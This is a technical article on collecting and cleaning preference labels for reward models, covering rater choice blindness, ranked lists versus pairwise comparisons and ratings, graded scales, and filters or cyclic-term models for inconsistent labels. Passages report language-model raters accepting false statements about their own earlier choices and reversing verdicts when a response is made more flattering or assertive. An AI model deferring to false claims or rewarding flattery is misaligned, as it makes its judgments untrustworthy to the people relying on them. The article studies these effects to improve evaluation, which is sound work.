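*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters' explanations of a cycle would be poor evidence that it belongs to them, though asking for explanations might be quicker than retesting. Fifty people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of those choices, each rater was shown the response they had rejected, told they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. Raters objected in only 18 of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

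For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one rater chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The rater praised it as specific and accurate.

That kind of answer was not the most common. The table shows what the raters' reasons referred to.

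| Reason given after the switch | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either response | 71 | 35.5% |

The 182 cases without an objection are not evidence that the raters had no preferences. Wu did not ask anyone to compare the same pair again, so the experiment does not measure how many would have chosen differently. The page showed one response alone, with no label to check it against. A rater with a firm preference could fail to recognize the text, or could notice the switch and assume that the website had made a mistake. The 69 cases in which raters described their original choice suggest that many remembered something about it. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, which adds some uncertainty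 to the counts.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a single label as a settled preference. In at least a fifth of cases, raters could justify the opposite of what they had just chosen, using details from the response they had rejected. Fluent reasons for all three choices in a cycle are therefore not evidence that the cycle is stable.

If raters often fail to recognize a switch within seconds, they are less likely to repeat an old answer in a retest just because they remember it. But the team should not show them their earlier answers, because a reminder could create the consistency that the retest is supposed to measure. Wu cites research in which people who received false feedback about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices.

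Language models need the same precaution. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time with that reasoning present, but 52% of the time when its first answer had been a bare choice. Each repeat should therefore go to the model as a separate request that leaves out the earlier answer. At temperature zero, repeats are useful only if the sides are swapped. An exact repeat will nearly always produce the same choice, so an error rate calculated from exact repeats would be close to zero even for a model that chooses by position alone.

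## Choosing between pairs, lists and ratings

Raters can produce a cycle only if they judge responses in separate pairs. A rater who ranks three responses in a list has to put one first and another last, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. Scoring each response separately prevents cycles too, because numbers have an order. Scores also rule out inconsistencies involving ties, since if A has the same score as B, and B has the same score as C, then A and C must have the same score.

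A team that switches from pairs to lists or ratings will see its cycles disappear, whatever caused them, so their disappearance is not evidence that the labels have improved.

### What a ranked list hides

Suppose a rater ranks the three packing lists that score 2, 1 and 0. The rater picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. Each time, a list's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to its score. The table compares this with judging the same lists in separate pairs under the Bradley–Terry model.

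| | Separate pairs | One ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors in the wrong order | 27% | 27% |
| Best and worst in the wrong order | 12% | 12% |
| Worst list beats both of the others | 3% | 9% |
| Cyclic triples | 12.7% | 0% |

The ranked list contains just as many wrong pairs, but none of them creates a cycle. Raters who shuffle the list without reading it, or who always leave the top response on top, also produce no cycles. Position bias raises the rank of whichever response came first, so the software should randomize the starting order for each rater.

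Ranking also forces raters to put items in order, even if they have no consistent order of preference. This may be why fewer of Birnbaum's participants made cyclic choices on one set of gambles after ranking it.

Johanson and Gips (1993), in *Paired Comparison Intransitivity*, give an example of what a team might lose by collecting rankings instead of pairs. They showed school principals all 36 pairs of nine traits and asked which trait in each pair they preferred in a new teacher. The 203 principals who gave complete answers averaged 3.85 cycles out of 84 triples, while random choices would average 21. Most preferred emotional traits to intellectual ones. Principals who had named an intellectual trait as the most important in an earlier open question averaged 5.7 cycles, against 3.6 for those who had named an emotional one. Johanson and Gips take this as a sign that the choices were harder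 for the first group. They expect a ranking would have given the traits similar scores without revealing this difficulty.

Even when people compare pairs, an absence of cycles is weak evidence of a stable preference order. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people were transitive within every group of choices, but only 26 kept the same order from one group to the next. The researchers altered the budgets between groups, so some people may have changed their order deliberately.

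### Ranking several responses at once

OpenAI used lists when it trained its InstructGPT models in 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. OpenAI then converted each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties.

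A ranking of n responses implies n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Ranking mostly saves reading, since a rater judging those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 responses instead of nine.

The 36 pairwise labels derived from a ranking of nine responses are not independent. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. A good sorting method needs at most 19 comparisons to find the ranking, and the remaining pairs follow from those. A single mistake can also produce many wrong labels, since a rater who ranks the worst response first gets all eight of its pairs wrong.

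When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs from ranked lists into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so OpenAI kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the pairs also need weights, because otherwise a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

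Mixing ranked lists with separately judged pairs can also distort the cycle rate. One ranking of nine responses adds 84 triples, all transitive. Twelve such rankings would about halve the cycle rate of a dataset with 1,000 triples that raters had judged pair by pair. Anyone who receives preference data as pairs should therefore ask whether the pairs came from rankings.

Rankings can still be inconsistent from one list to another. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using two Llama 3 models as raters. In separate pairs, the smaller model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of samples, and the larger one did so in 7.6%. These figures include any case in which A failed to beat C, so they aren't rates of strict cycles. The researchers then had the models rank three responses. Replacing the third response with a different one reversed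 the order of A and B in 10.5% of samples for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. When the replaced response came first in the list, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be near-ties that any change to the prompt would have flipped. But ranking clearly didn't make the models consistent, and counting cycles would not have detected the reversals.

There is little evidence on how long a list should be. In *How Many Alternatives Can Be Ranked?*, Ock, Yi and colleagues had 300 people compare descriptions of health problems in pairs and also rank them in lists of three, four and five. The two formats gave the same preference 82.8% of the time. Preferences estimated from lists of five correlated best with the paired results (0.89, against 0.79 for lists of three), so Ock and colleagues suggest that five is the better length. But each person ranked two lists of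 each length, and two lists of five imply 20 pairs while two lists of three imply only 6, so the longer lists may have done better just by supplying more data. Chat responses are also much longer than these descriptions, so four or five seems a sensible limit unless the responses are very short.

### Ratings compared with pairs

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no sign that people compare chat responses more reliably than they rate them, although developers often assume this. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, saying which was better and by how much. Agreement between the two students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, on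 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The students' ratings implied the same verdict as their direct comparisons only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the two formats favored opposite responses, and in the other 28% one format gave a tie and the other a preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. They may be right, but raters often change their answers even when the format stays the same. The students never repeated either format, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from switching formats.

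*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement among experts from comparisons than from ratings. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 50 paintings each and compared 612 pairs of them. All five experts in a genre agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 29% when the researchers converted their ratings into pairwise verdicts. However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

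The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for the ratings. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts. Ratings from three experts reached 0.91 in about a fifth of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues measured each format against its own final ranking. Still, a team with a fixed budget might get more from several people's ratings than from one person's comparisons.

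The same experts' results also show that a low cycle rate can occur alongside inconsistent answers. Only 0.1% to 4.5% of each expert's triples violated transitivity, yet the experts changed between 7% and 22% of their answers when they saw a pair again. The paintings ranged from poor to good, so most triples included a large gap in quality, and a wrong answer on a close pair seldom produced a cycle.

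In a third approach, raters mark errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two translations side by side, or only say which of two was better on a five-step scale. The same three people judged each text in all three formats.

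| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Choosing between two translations was much quicker than marking errors but hardly improved agreement. Marking errors with the translations side by side improved it more, at least for German. It also made raters more consistent across the two translations. When both contained the same error, raters marked the same words in both 68% of the time for Chinese to English, up from 27% when they saw one translation at a time. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. The one-at-a-time labels came from an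 earlier project, so some of the improvement could have come from experience.

Asking raters to mark errors might also reduce cycles. If a rater notices a mistake in response A when comparing it with C but overlooks it when comparing A with B, the three choices can form a cycle. Song and colleagues couldn't test this because they compared translation systems in fixed pairs that never formed a complete triple.

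The case for ratings is stronger when the raters are language models. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of responses and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of verdicts from direct comparisons but only 9% of those based on separate scores. Reversals would also be rare on a scale where most responses got the same score, but only because the scale couldn't separate good responses from bad. In another test, however, where software could check whether a response had followed its formatting instructions, scores still identified the better response after the worse one had been made more assertive, while comparisons often failed to.

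Those reversals need not produce cycles, because a preference for an assertive tone becomes part of each response's score. A model can therefore be easily misled in pairwise comparisons and still appear perfectly transitive.

### Graded strength scales

On a graded scale, raters mark how much better the preferred response is, usually with options such as "slightly better" and "much better". This helps identify cycles that come from forced choices between equally good responses. *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons* (De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov, 2013) describes a shopper who must divide seven points between two brands and has no real preference. The shopper might give B four points against three for A, C four against three for B, and A four against three for C. These choices form a cycle, but the narrow margins show that it means little. If a rater chooses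 "much better" for all three comparisons in a cycle, the team has more reason to retest.

The labels carry some information about reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters chose the same response again for 74% of the pairs they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", though with only 75 pairs in the retest, a difference of this size could be chance. Restricting the data to clear preferences also left only 291 of the 673 pairs in which raters had a preference.

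Turning the grades into numbers and looking for a cyclic component can mislead. Suppose "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 2, and a rater finds A much better than B, B much better than C, and A much better than C. The sum around the loop is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 instead of zero, only because the scale stops at 2 and cannot record a gap of 4. A safer check is whether the grade for A over C is at least as strong as the grades for A over B and B over C.

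De Beuckelaer and colleagues tested how fine the scale should be. They had 122 students choose between five brands of bottled water, two at a time. At least two weeks later, the students divided 5, 7, 9 or 11 points between the two brands in each pair. An odd total rules out an even split, so five points allow three strengths of preference for either brand and eleven allow six.

| Points to divide | Students | At least one transitivity error | At least one changed preference since the first round |
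|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 8% | 60% |
| 7 | 31 | 16% | 19% |
| 9 | 33 | 3% | 15% |
| 11 | 33 | 3% | 15% |

The paper recommends nine points, or seven if a team wants a simpler task. This recommendation relies heavily on a few students, since 3% of 33 is one student and 16% of 31 is five. Students in the five-point group were about three times as likely as those in the seven-point group to have changed a preference, but only half as likely to have made a transitivity error, so counting cycles would have made the five-point group look more reliable.

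For chat responses, two strengths on each side and a tie option are probably enough. No study here shows that raters can use finer grades consistently, and they already differ in how they use coarse ones. Individual experts in Zhao and colleagues' study called between 0% and 26% of pairs ties. Their ratings differed even more, with one expert giving the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81%. A team should compare each rater's "slightly" with that rater's own "much", rather than with another rater's grades.

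*ResponseRank* (2025) lists other ways to ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. They can move a slider, or they can see two pairs, choose the pair that is easier to decide and judge only that one. The second method would reduce cycles by leaving out the hard comparisons, which are the most likely to complete a cycle.

### Asking raters to reconsider a cycle

Software can also detect a cycle as soon as it appears and ask the rater to look again. An article in the market research magazine Quirk's suggests that computer-assisted interviews could question people about inconsistent answers until they fix them. This lets a rater who misread a response or clicked the wrong button correct the mistake while they still remember the text.

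A rater can remove a cycle by reversing any one of its three choices, which makes the labels consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C and the rater makes errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Half of the rater's cycles then contain one wrong choice and half contain two, for an average of 1.5. If the rater reverses one of the three choices at random to finish quickly, every cycle disappears, but the average number of wrong choices is still 1.5.

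Asking for a reason would not prevent this. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), everyone who saw a set of inconsistent statements easily thought of an explanation for them. Wu's raters likewise defended responses they had rejected moments earlier. A rater with a truly cyclic preference would probably also comply, since the message implies that something is wrong.

A gentler invitation to revise may change little. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) let people revise their probability estimates after working through related questions. Only 30% changed any. Among them, 12.8% of the inconsistent judgments became consistent, and 3.5% of the consistent ones became inconsistent. These were probability estimates rather than preferences, but they show that revising can also introduce inconsistencies.

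A blind retest of all three pairs is usually better than showing the rater the cycle. If a team uses reconsideration prompts, it should also send them for some transitive triples, so that raters don't take a prompt as a sign of a mistake. Raters should be able to keep all three answers or call two responses equal, and the team should store the original labels next to the revised ones. It also needs to measure accuracy separately from consistency, which it could do with pairs that have a known better response. *(De)Noise* (2024) measured the two separately in an experiment where people reviewed their earlier estimates about 30 apartments.

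### Matching the interface to the problem

Most projects can reasonably collect most of their labels in whichever format gives the most useful data per hour, while having raters compare all three pairs separately for a small sample of triples. Short lists suit prompts with several responses, and ratings suit criteria that a rater can check one response at a time. The sample of pairs shows whether raters are careless or undecided, which the main dataset can't. If the sample contains too many cycles, the team should change the part of the interface that causes them.

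| Interface choice | Cause of cycles it addresses | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs with random sides | Layouts that favor one direction around a triple | Position bias, which now looks like ordinary noise |
| Tie option | Arbitrary choices between equal responses | Small real differences that raters skip to save effort |
| Graded strength scale | None directly, but it marks cycles among near-equal responses | Differences in what raters mean by "much better" |
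| Marking errors side by side | Flaws that a rater notices in one pair and misses in another | Qualities that are hard to mark, such as tone |
| Short sessions | Random errors from tiredness | Shortcuts that a rater uses from the start |
| All three pairs from one rater in one batch | Changes of guideline or rater within a triple | Drift from one batch to the next |
| Ranking a list | All cycles within the list, whatever their cause | Carelessness, list-order bias and real cyclic preferences |
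| Rating single responses | All cycles within one rater's scores | Shifting standards and differences smaller than one step |
| Prompt to reconsider a cycle | Misreadings and wrong clicks | Arbitrary corrections and real cyclic preferences |

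## Handling cyclic labels before training a reward model

Even a careful project will have some cycles left when reward model training begins. The team can keep those labels, collect them again, drop or downweight some, or train a model that can represent cycles. The best choice depends on what caused the cycles, which is seldom clear from the labels alone.

### What a reward model learns from a cycle

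Training adjusts a Bradley–Terry reward model to reduce its loss on each label:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)).

Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. The push equals 1 minus the probability the model already gives the winner. In a balanced cycle with equal scores, each response gets an upward push of 0.5 from its win and a downward push of 0.5 from its loss, so the scores stay equal.

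The model does learn an order from an unbalanced cycle. Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, and that the annotation procedure distorted only the third figure. The true score gap is then 1.39 between A and B and between B and C, and without the distortion raters would have chosen A over C 94% of the time. The table shows the scores the model learns from equal numbers of labels on each pair, depending on how the team handles the labels before training.

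| Treatment of the labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Reverse every label on A and C | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Give the labels on A and C a quarter of the weight | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Drop the labels on A and C | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Drop the labels on B and C | 0.33 | −1.06 | 0.73 |
| Drop the labels on A and B | −0.73 | 1.06 | −0.33 |

Keeping all the labels gives the right order, but the gaps between scores are only a fifth of their true size. Dropping the distorted pair recovers the true scores. The last three rows all fit their remaining labels perfectly, but each ranks a different response first, so a perfect fit after dropping a pair is not evidence that the team dropped the right one.

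A reward model computes each response's score from its text, so labels on one prompt affect scores on others. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that reward data typically compare each response only once. Such data contain no visible cycles but can still contain conflicting labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format.

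### The case for each option

Keeping all the labels makes sense if the cycles are ordinary noise. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. If so, most cycles will involve responses of nearly equal quality, for which nearly equal scores are about right. They also argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so shrunken gaps between scores do no harm when a developer uses the model to pick the best of several responses. The gaps matter more in reinforcement learning, which usually weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

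Relabeling is the only option that adds information. If the gaps are like those between the packing lists, 1,000 triples will contain about 127 cycles, and relabeling all three pairs in each cycle will take about 380 labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that their own carefully checked labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so the relabeling would cost between $40 and $270. The team should add the new labels to the old ones instead of replacing them, and show each pair with its sides swapped, as in any retest.

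However, relabeling cyclic triples will miss most of the wrong labels. In the packing list example, about 29% of them are in cyclic triples, and the other 71% are in triples that look consistent. Every method that starts from cycles has this limit.

Dropping labels works well when the team has independent evidence against them, such as signs that a rater always clicks left or that a batch was labeled under an outdated guideline. The team should then drop all the labels with that fault, including those that aren't part of a cycle. Downweighting suits labels that are doubtful but still informative, such as those from the end of a long session.

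If the cycle is the only evidence that a label is wrong, dropping one of its three labels is a guess. Cycles from Bradley–Terry noise contain one or two wrong labels equally often, so a label picked at random from the three is as likely to be right as wrong. Dropping one leaves two labels that are no more reliable, but the reward model will learn a definite order from them, whereas it would learn equal scores from all three.

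### Removing the fewest labels

Larger sets of responses provide more evidence about which label is wrong, because each label can be checked against several others. The usual approach is to find the smallest set of labels whose removal leaves no cycle. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set, and Slater proposed its size as a measure of inconsistency.

For a few responses, software can find the answer by trying every order:

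1. List all possible orders of the responses. Four responses have 24 orders and eight have 40,320.
2. For each order, count the labels that contradict it.
3. Pick the order with the fewest contradictions and drop those labels.

The number of orders grows too fast for large sets, so there are also quick approximations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use one that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds the order from both ends:

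1. If a response has no losses against the other remaining responses, put it in the next place from the front.
2. If a response has no wins against the others, put it in the next place from the back.
3. If neither kind exists, take the response with the most wins minus losses and put it in the next place from the front.
4. Repeat until every response has a place, then drop the labels that contradict the order.

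In the example of the four packing lists, the only wrong label is D over A. Trying every order shows that dropping this label removes both cycles, and that dropping any other single label does not. In the approximation, A and B tie for the most wins minus losses. If the software takes A first, it ends with the order A, B, C, D and drops only the wrong label. If it takes B first, it drops two labels, at least one of them correct. With eight or fewer responses, there is little reason to accept that risk instead of trying every order.

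Neither method helps with a lone triple that has one label per pair, because removing any of the three labels breaks the cycle. If there are several labels per pair, the team can weight each pair by its margin and drop the one with the narrowest margin, as in the 80%, 80%, 60% example. This assumes that distorted pairs have narrow margins, but a strong position bias can easily give them wide ones.

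### Two filters for language-model raters

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also propose the Cycle Incidence Rate, the share of prompts with at least one cycle among their responses. With four responses per prompt, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It can't be compared with the share of triples that are cyclic, because each set of four responses contains four triples. If a coin flip decided each pairwise comparison, with no ties, the rate would be about 62%.

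A rater that produces fewer cycles can be less accurate. When Qwen3-32B judged responses under several different prompts, the prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). According to the paper, cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer chances for a cycle.

Their filter removes cycles with the approximation above, then sets each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. They used these rewards to train Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning and tested the trained model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

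| How the training used the labels | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Share of wins, cycles left in | 51.6 |
| Reversing conflicting labels | 51.0 |
| Least-squares scores, cycles left in | 52.5 |
| Dropping conflicting labels | 52.9 |

Each method had five runs, and scores varied by about one point between runs. The 1.3-point gain from filtering could therefore be chance, and its 0.4-point advantage over least squares almost certainly could be. The 0.9-point difference between the two methods that left the cycles in also suggests noise, because those methods should give nearly identical rewards. When every pair has a winner, least-squares scores increase linearly with the number of wins, and training rescales the rewards within each prompt, so the two methods should differ mainly in how they treat ties.

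Liu, Zhang and colleagues state that the method assumes cycles come mostly from random error, and they acknowledge that the filter could remove valid labels where preferences are truly cyclic. In their supporting simulations, 85% of the dropped labels were wrong, compared with 20% of all labels. But those simulations used 8 to 12 responses and the same error rate for every pair, however large the gap between the responses. If errors are concentrated in close pairs, fewer of them will create cycles. The filter is also less accurate on small sets: with three responses and the same 20% error rate, only 40% of the dropped labels would be wrong.

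Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, filter labels that will train another language model to be a rater. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the rater about each pair in both orders, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.
2. Find groups of three or more responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each response to every other, ignoring groups where all pairs tie.
3. Rank the responses within each group by their number of wins, with equal numbers counting as a tie.
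4. Keep only the labels that agree with the new ranking.

The filter kept about 80% of the labels. It made the trained raters noticeably more consistent, reducing the share of responses in such groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, but their agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The 64.3% does not mean that most responses were in strict cycles, because ties or even a single label can link a group together. In the four packing lists, the wrong label D over A puts all four responses in one group, so the measure would be 100%. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the new ranking ties A with B and C with D. The filter therefore deletes two correct labels, A over B and C over D, along with the wrong one.

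Both papers concern language-model raters, which can label every pair cheaply. Projects with human raters rarely collect that many labels per prompt, and a cycle that a person repeats may have other causes.

### Correcting labels with outside evidence

Another way to handle conflicts is to look for labels that contradict trusted human judgments, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did for Skywork AI's reward models. They started with 40 million public preference pairs, most of them containing text written by language models. They neither assumed that these preferences were transitive nor searched for individual cycles.

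Language models described each pair in an initial pool of up to a million, including whether the preference was objective and how controversial it was. The researchers expected cycles and conflicts to cluster among the roughly one quarter of pairs that were subjective or contentious. They then trained a reward model, compared its predictions with human-checked labels, and looked for more pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models relabeled these new pairs with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

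The table shows how often different methods agreed with the checked labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The checked labels came from the same project and guidelines, which favors methods that use them as examples. The lower figures for people working alone therefore don't prove that their preferences were less accurate.

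For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the researchers trained a second reward model only on human-checked labels. Their strictest filter kept a public label if it matched the judgment of this model and of either the first reward model or the language models. In a later check of a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models together had kept and 92% of those they had flipped. The figures were 71% and 60% for two older reward models used in the same way.

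Adding the flipped pairs to the training data raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, whereas flipping had made results slightly worse in the experiment by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that a label contradicting two models trained with human guidance is probably wrong, while one contradicting an order built from other noisy labels may well be right. The Skywork figures measure agreement and accuracy, so they don't show how many cycles the process resolved.

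### When cleaning removes real preferences

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) tested whether people feel better represented once their cycles are removed. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues describe the experiment in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*. Eighteen students compared cars in pairs, and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better.

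Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, repeated the test with 31 people and added a version in which participants could revise their own most inconsistent answers. In a task about how they would rather travel to an airport, 22 participants revised their answers and then chose among three rankings without knowing how each was made. Their choices were close to evenly split, with nine choosing the ranking based on their revisions, seven the automatic correction and six the original.

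The participants also judged which of five cities were closest to Portsmouth, a question with a correct answer. The original ranking was closest to the truth in 20 of the 31 cases, the revised one in 9 and the automatic one in 2. This is weaker evidence against correction than it appears, because 13 participants revised nothing, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If the 20 includes all of them, the original ranking was closest in only 7 of the other 18 cases. Automatic correction did badly whether or not those 13 participants are counted.

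These studies are small and cover cars, travel and distances. Their participants also said how strongly they preferred each option, so some of the inconsistencies were in strength rather than direction. The studies can't show that filtering harms reward models, but they undermine the assumption that a more consistent set of answers is closer to what the person wanted.

Filtering pooled labels can also hide disagreement between raters. If a single label from a minority of raters completes a cycle with the majority's labels, a filter may drop that label. The remaining labels then match the majority's order, so the reward model trains on data with no sign that any rater disagreed.

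In Condorcet's paradox, there is no majority order to recover. Dropping any one pair from the cycle leaves the ranking held by one of the three groups, so the algorithm's tie-breaking rule would determine which group's preferences the reward model learns.

Guidelines can remove disagreement even earlier. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had raters follow instructions written for each pair. They acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, and that not all the pairs they discarded were wrong or useless.

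A team can check whether its filter is removing a point of view by counting the dropped labels from each rater, or from each group of raters with similar preferences. If one group supplied 30% of the labels but 60% of those dropped, the filter is probably removing that group's point of view. The team should also test the reward model on unfiltered labels, because a test set cleaned by the same filter will favor the model trained on cleaned data.

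### Models with a cyclic term

A reward model can also keep the cycles by representing them. The model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives each response a score and a direction. In its simplest version, the direction is a point on a clock face, and

log-odds of A over B = (a − b) + k × sin(angle clockwise from A to B).

If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, each response is 120 degrees behind the next, so the second term favors A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. With scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and k at 0.58, the formula gives log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5 for these comparisons, the same values as in the earlier example of a cyclic component. The full model lets k depend on the prompt.

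An older design, the General Preference Model, uses directions without a separate score. It can represent cycles, but it can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Adding a separate score solves this, because a high enough score outweighs any cyclic term. In tests on artificial cycles with one such response, the model that combined directions with a score learned faster and reached higher accuracy.

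On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models, the combined model scored 1.23 points above the better of the two older designs when built on a small language model, and 0.85 points above it on a larger one. These gains are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic. In most of the benchmark, models pick one good response from four, which they can do without representing cycles. The gains are also close to the noise, since removing one of the model's constraints raised its score by 0.58 points in one version. The paper also notes that the cyclic term may have absorbed some transitive preference.

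The cyclic term can also fit artifacts of the annotation procedure. In the model, swapping two responses exactly flips the sign of the log-odds, so there is no term for presentation order. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the model will therefore fit position bias as if it were a cyclic preference. A change in guidelines between batches can have the same effect if certain kinds of pairs fall mostly in one batch.

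### Refitting with order and batch terms

Before trusting a cyclic term, the team should refit the model with terms for the procedure:

log-odds of A over B = (a − b) + cyclic term + h × side + w × (length of A − length of B).

Here h × side is the earlier order term for position bias, and w has a separate value for each batch. The batch effect has to act through some property of the responses, because a batch by itself favors neither A nor B. This example uses length, but the team should use whichever property the guideline change concerned.

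Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have gaps of 0.3 between neighbors, and raters have a position bias h of 1 but no cyclic preferences. The software shows A left of B, B left of C and C left of A for 80% of the labels, and the reverse layout for the other 20%. With enough labels, the two fits give the following results.

| Terms in the model | Gap between neighbors | Position bias | Cyclic term on each pair |
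|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and cyclic term | 0.26 | not included | 0.57 |
| Scores, cyclic term and side | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first fit, the cyclic term is twice as large as the gap between neighbors. It disappears once the model includes the side on which each response appeared.

The team can estimate the order term only if the layout varied. If no pair appears in more than one batch, the team may also need shared pairs to estimate the batch effect. With real data the cyclic term will rarely fall to exactly zero, so the team should compare the models on held-out prompts. If the cyclic term improves predictions only when the order and batch terms are missing, it was probably fitting effects of the annotation procedure.

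The same terms are useful in an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, where they add only a few parameters. When the trained model scores new responses, the team sets h to zero, because a response on its own has no side. The team has to choose w based on the guideline it wants the model to follow, rather than set it to zero, because each batch's value reflects how its guidelines treated length.
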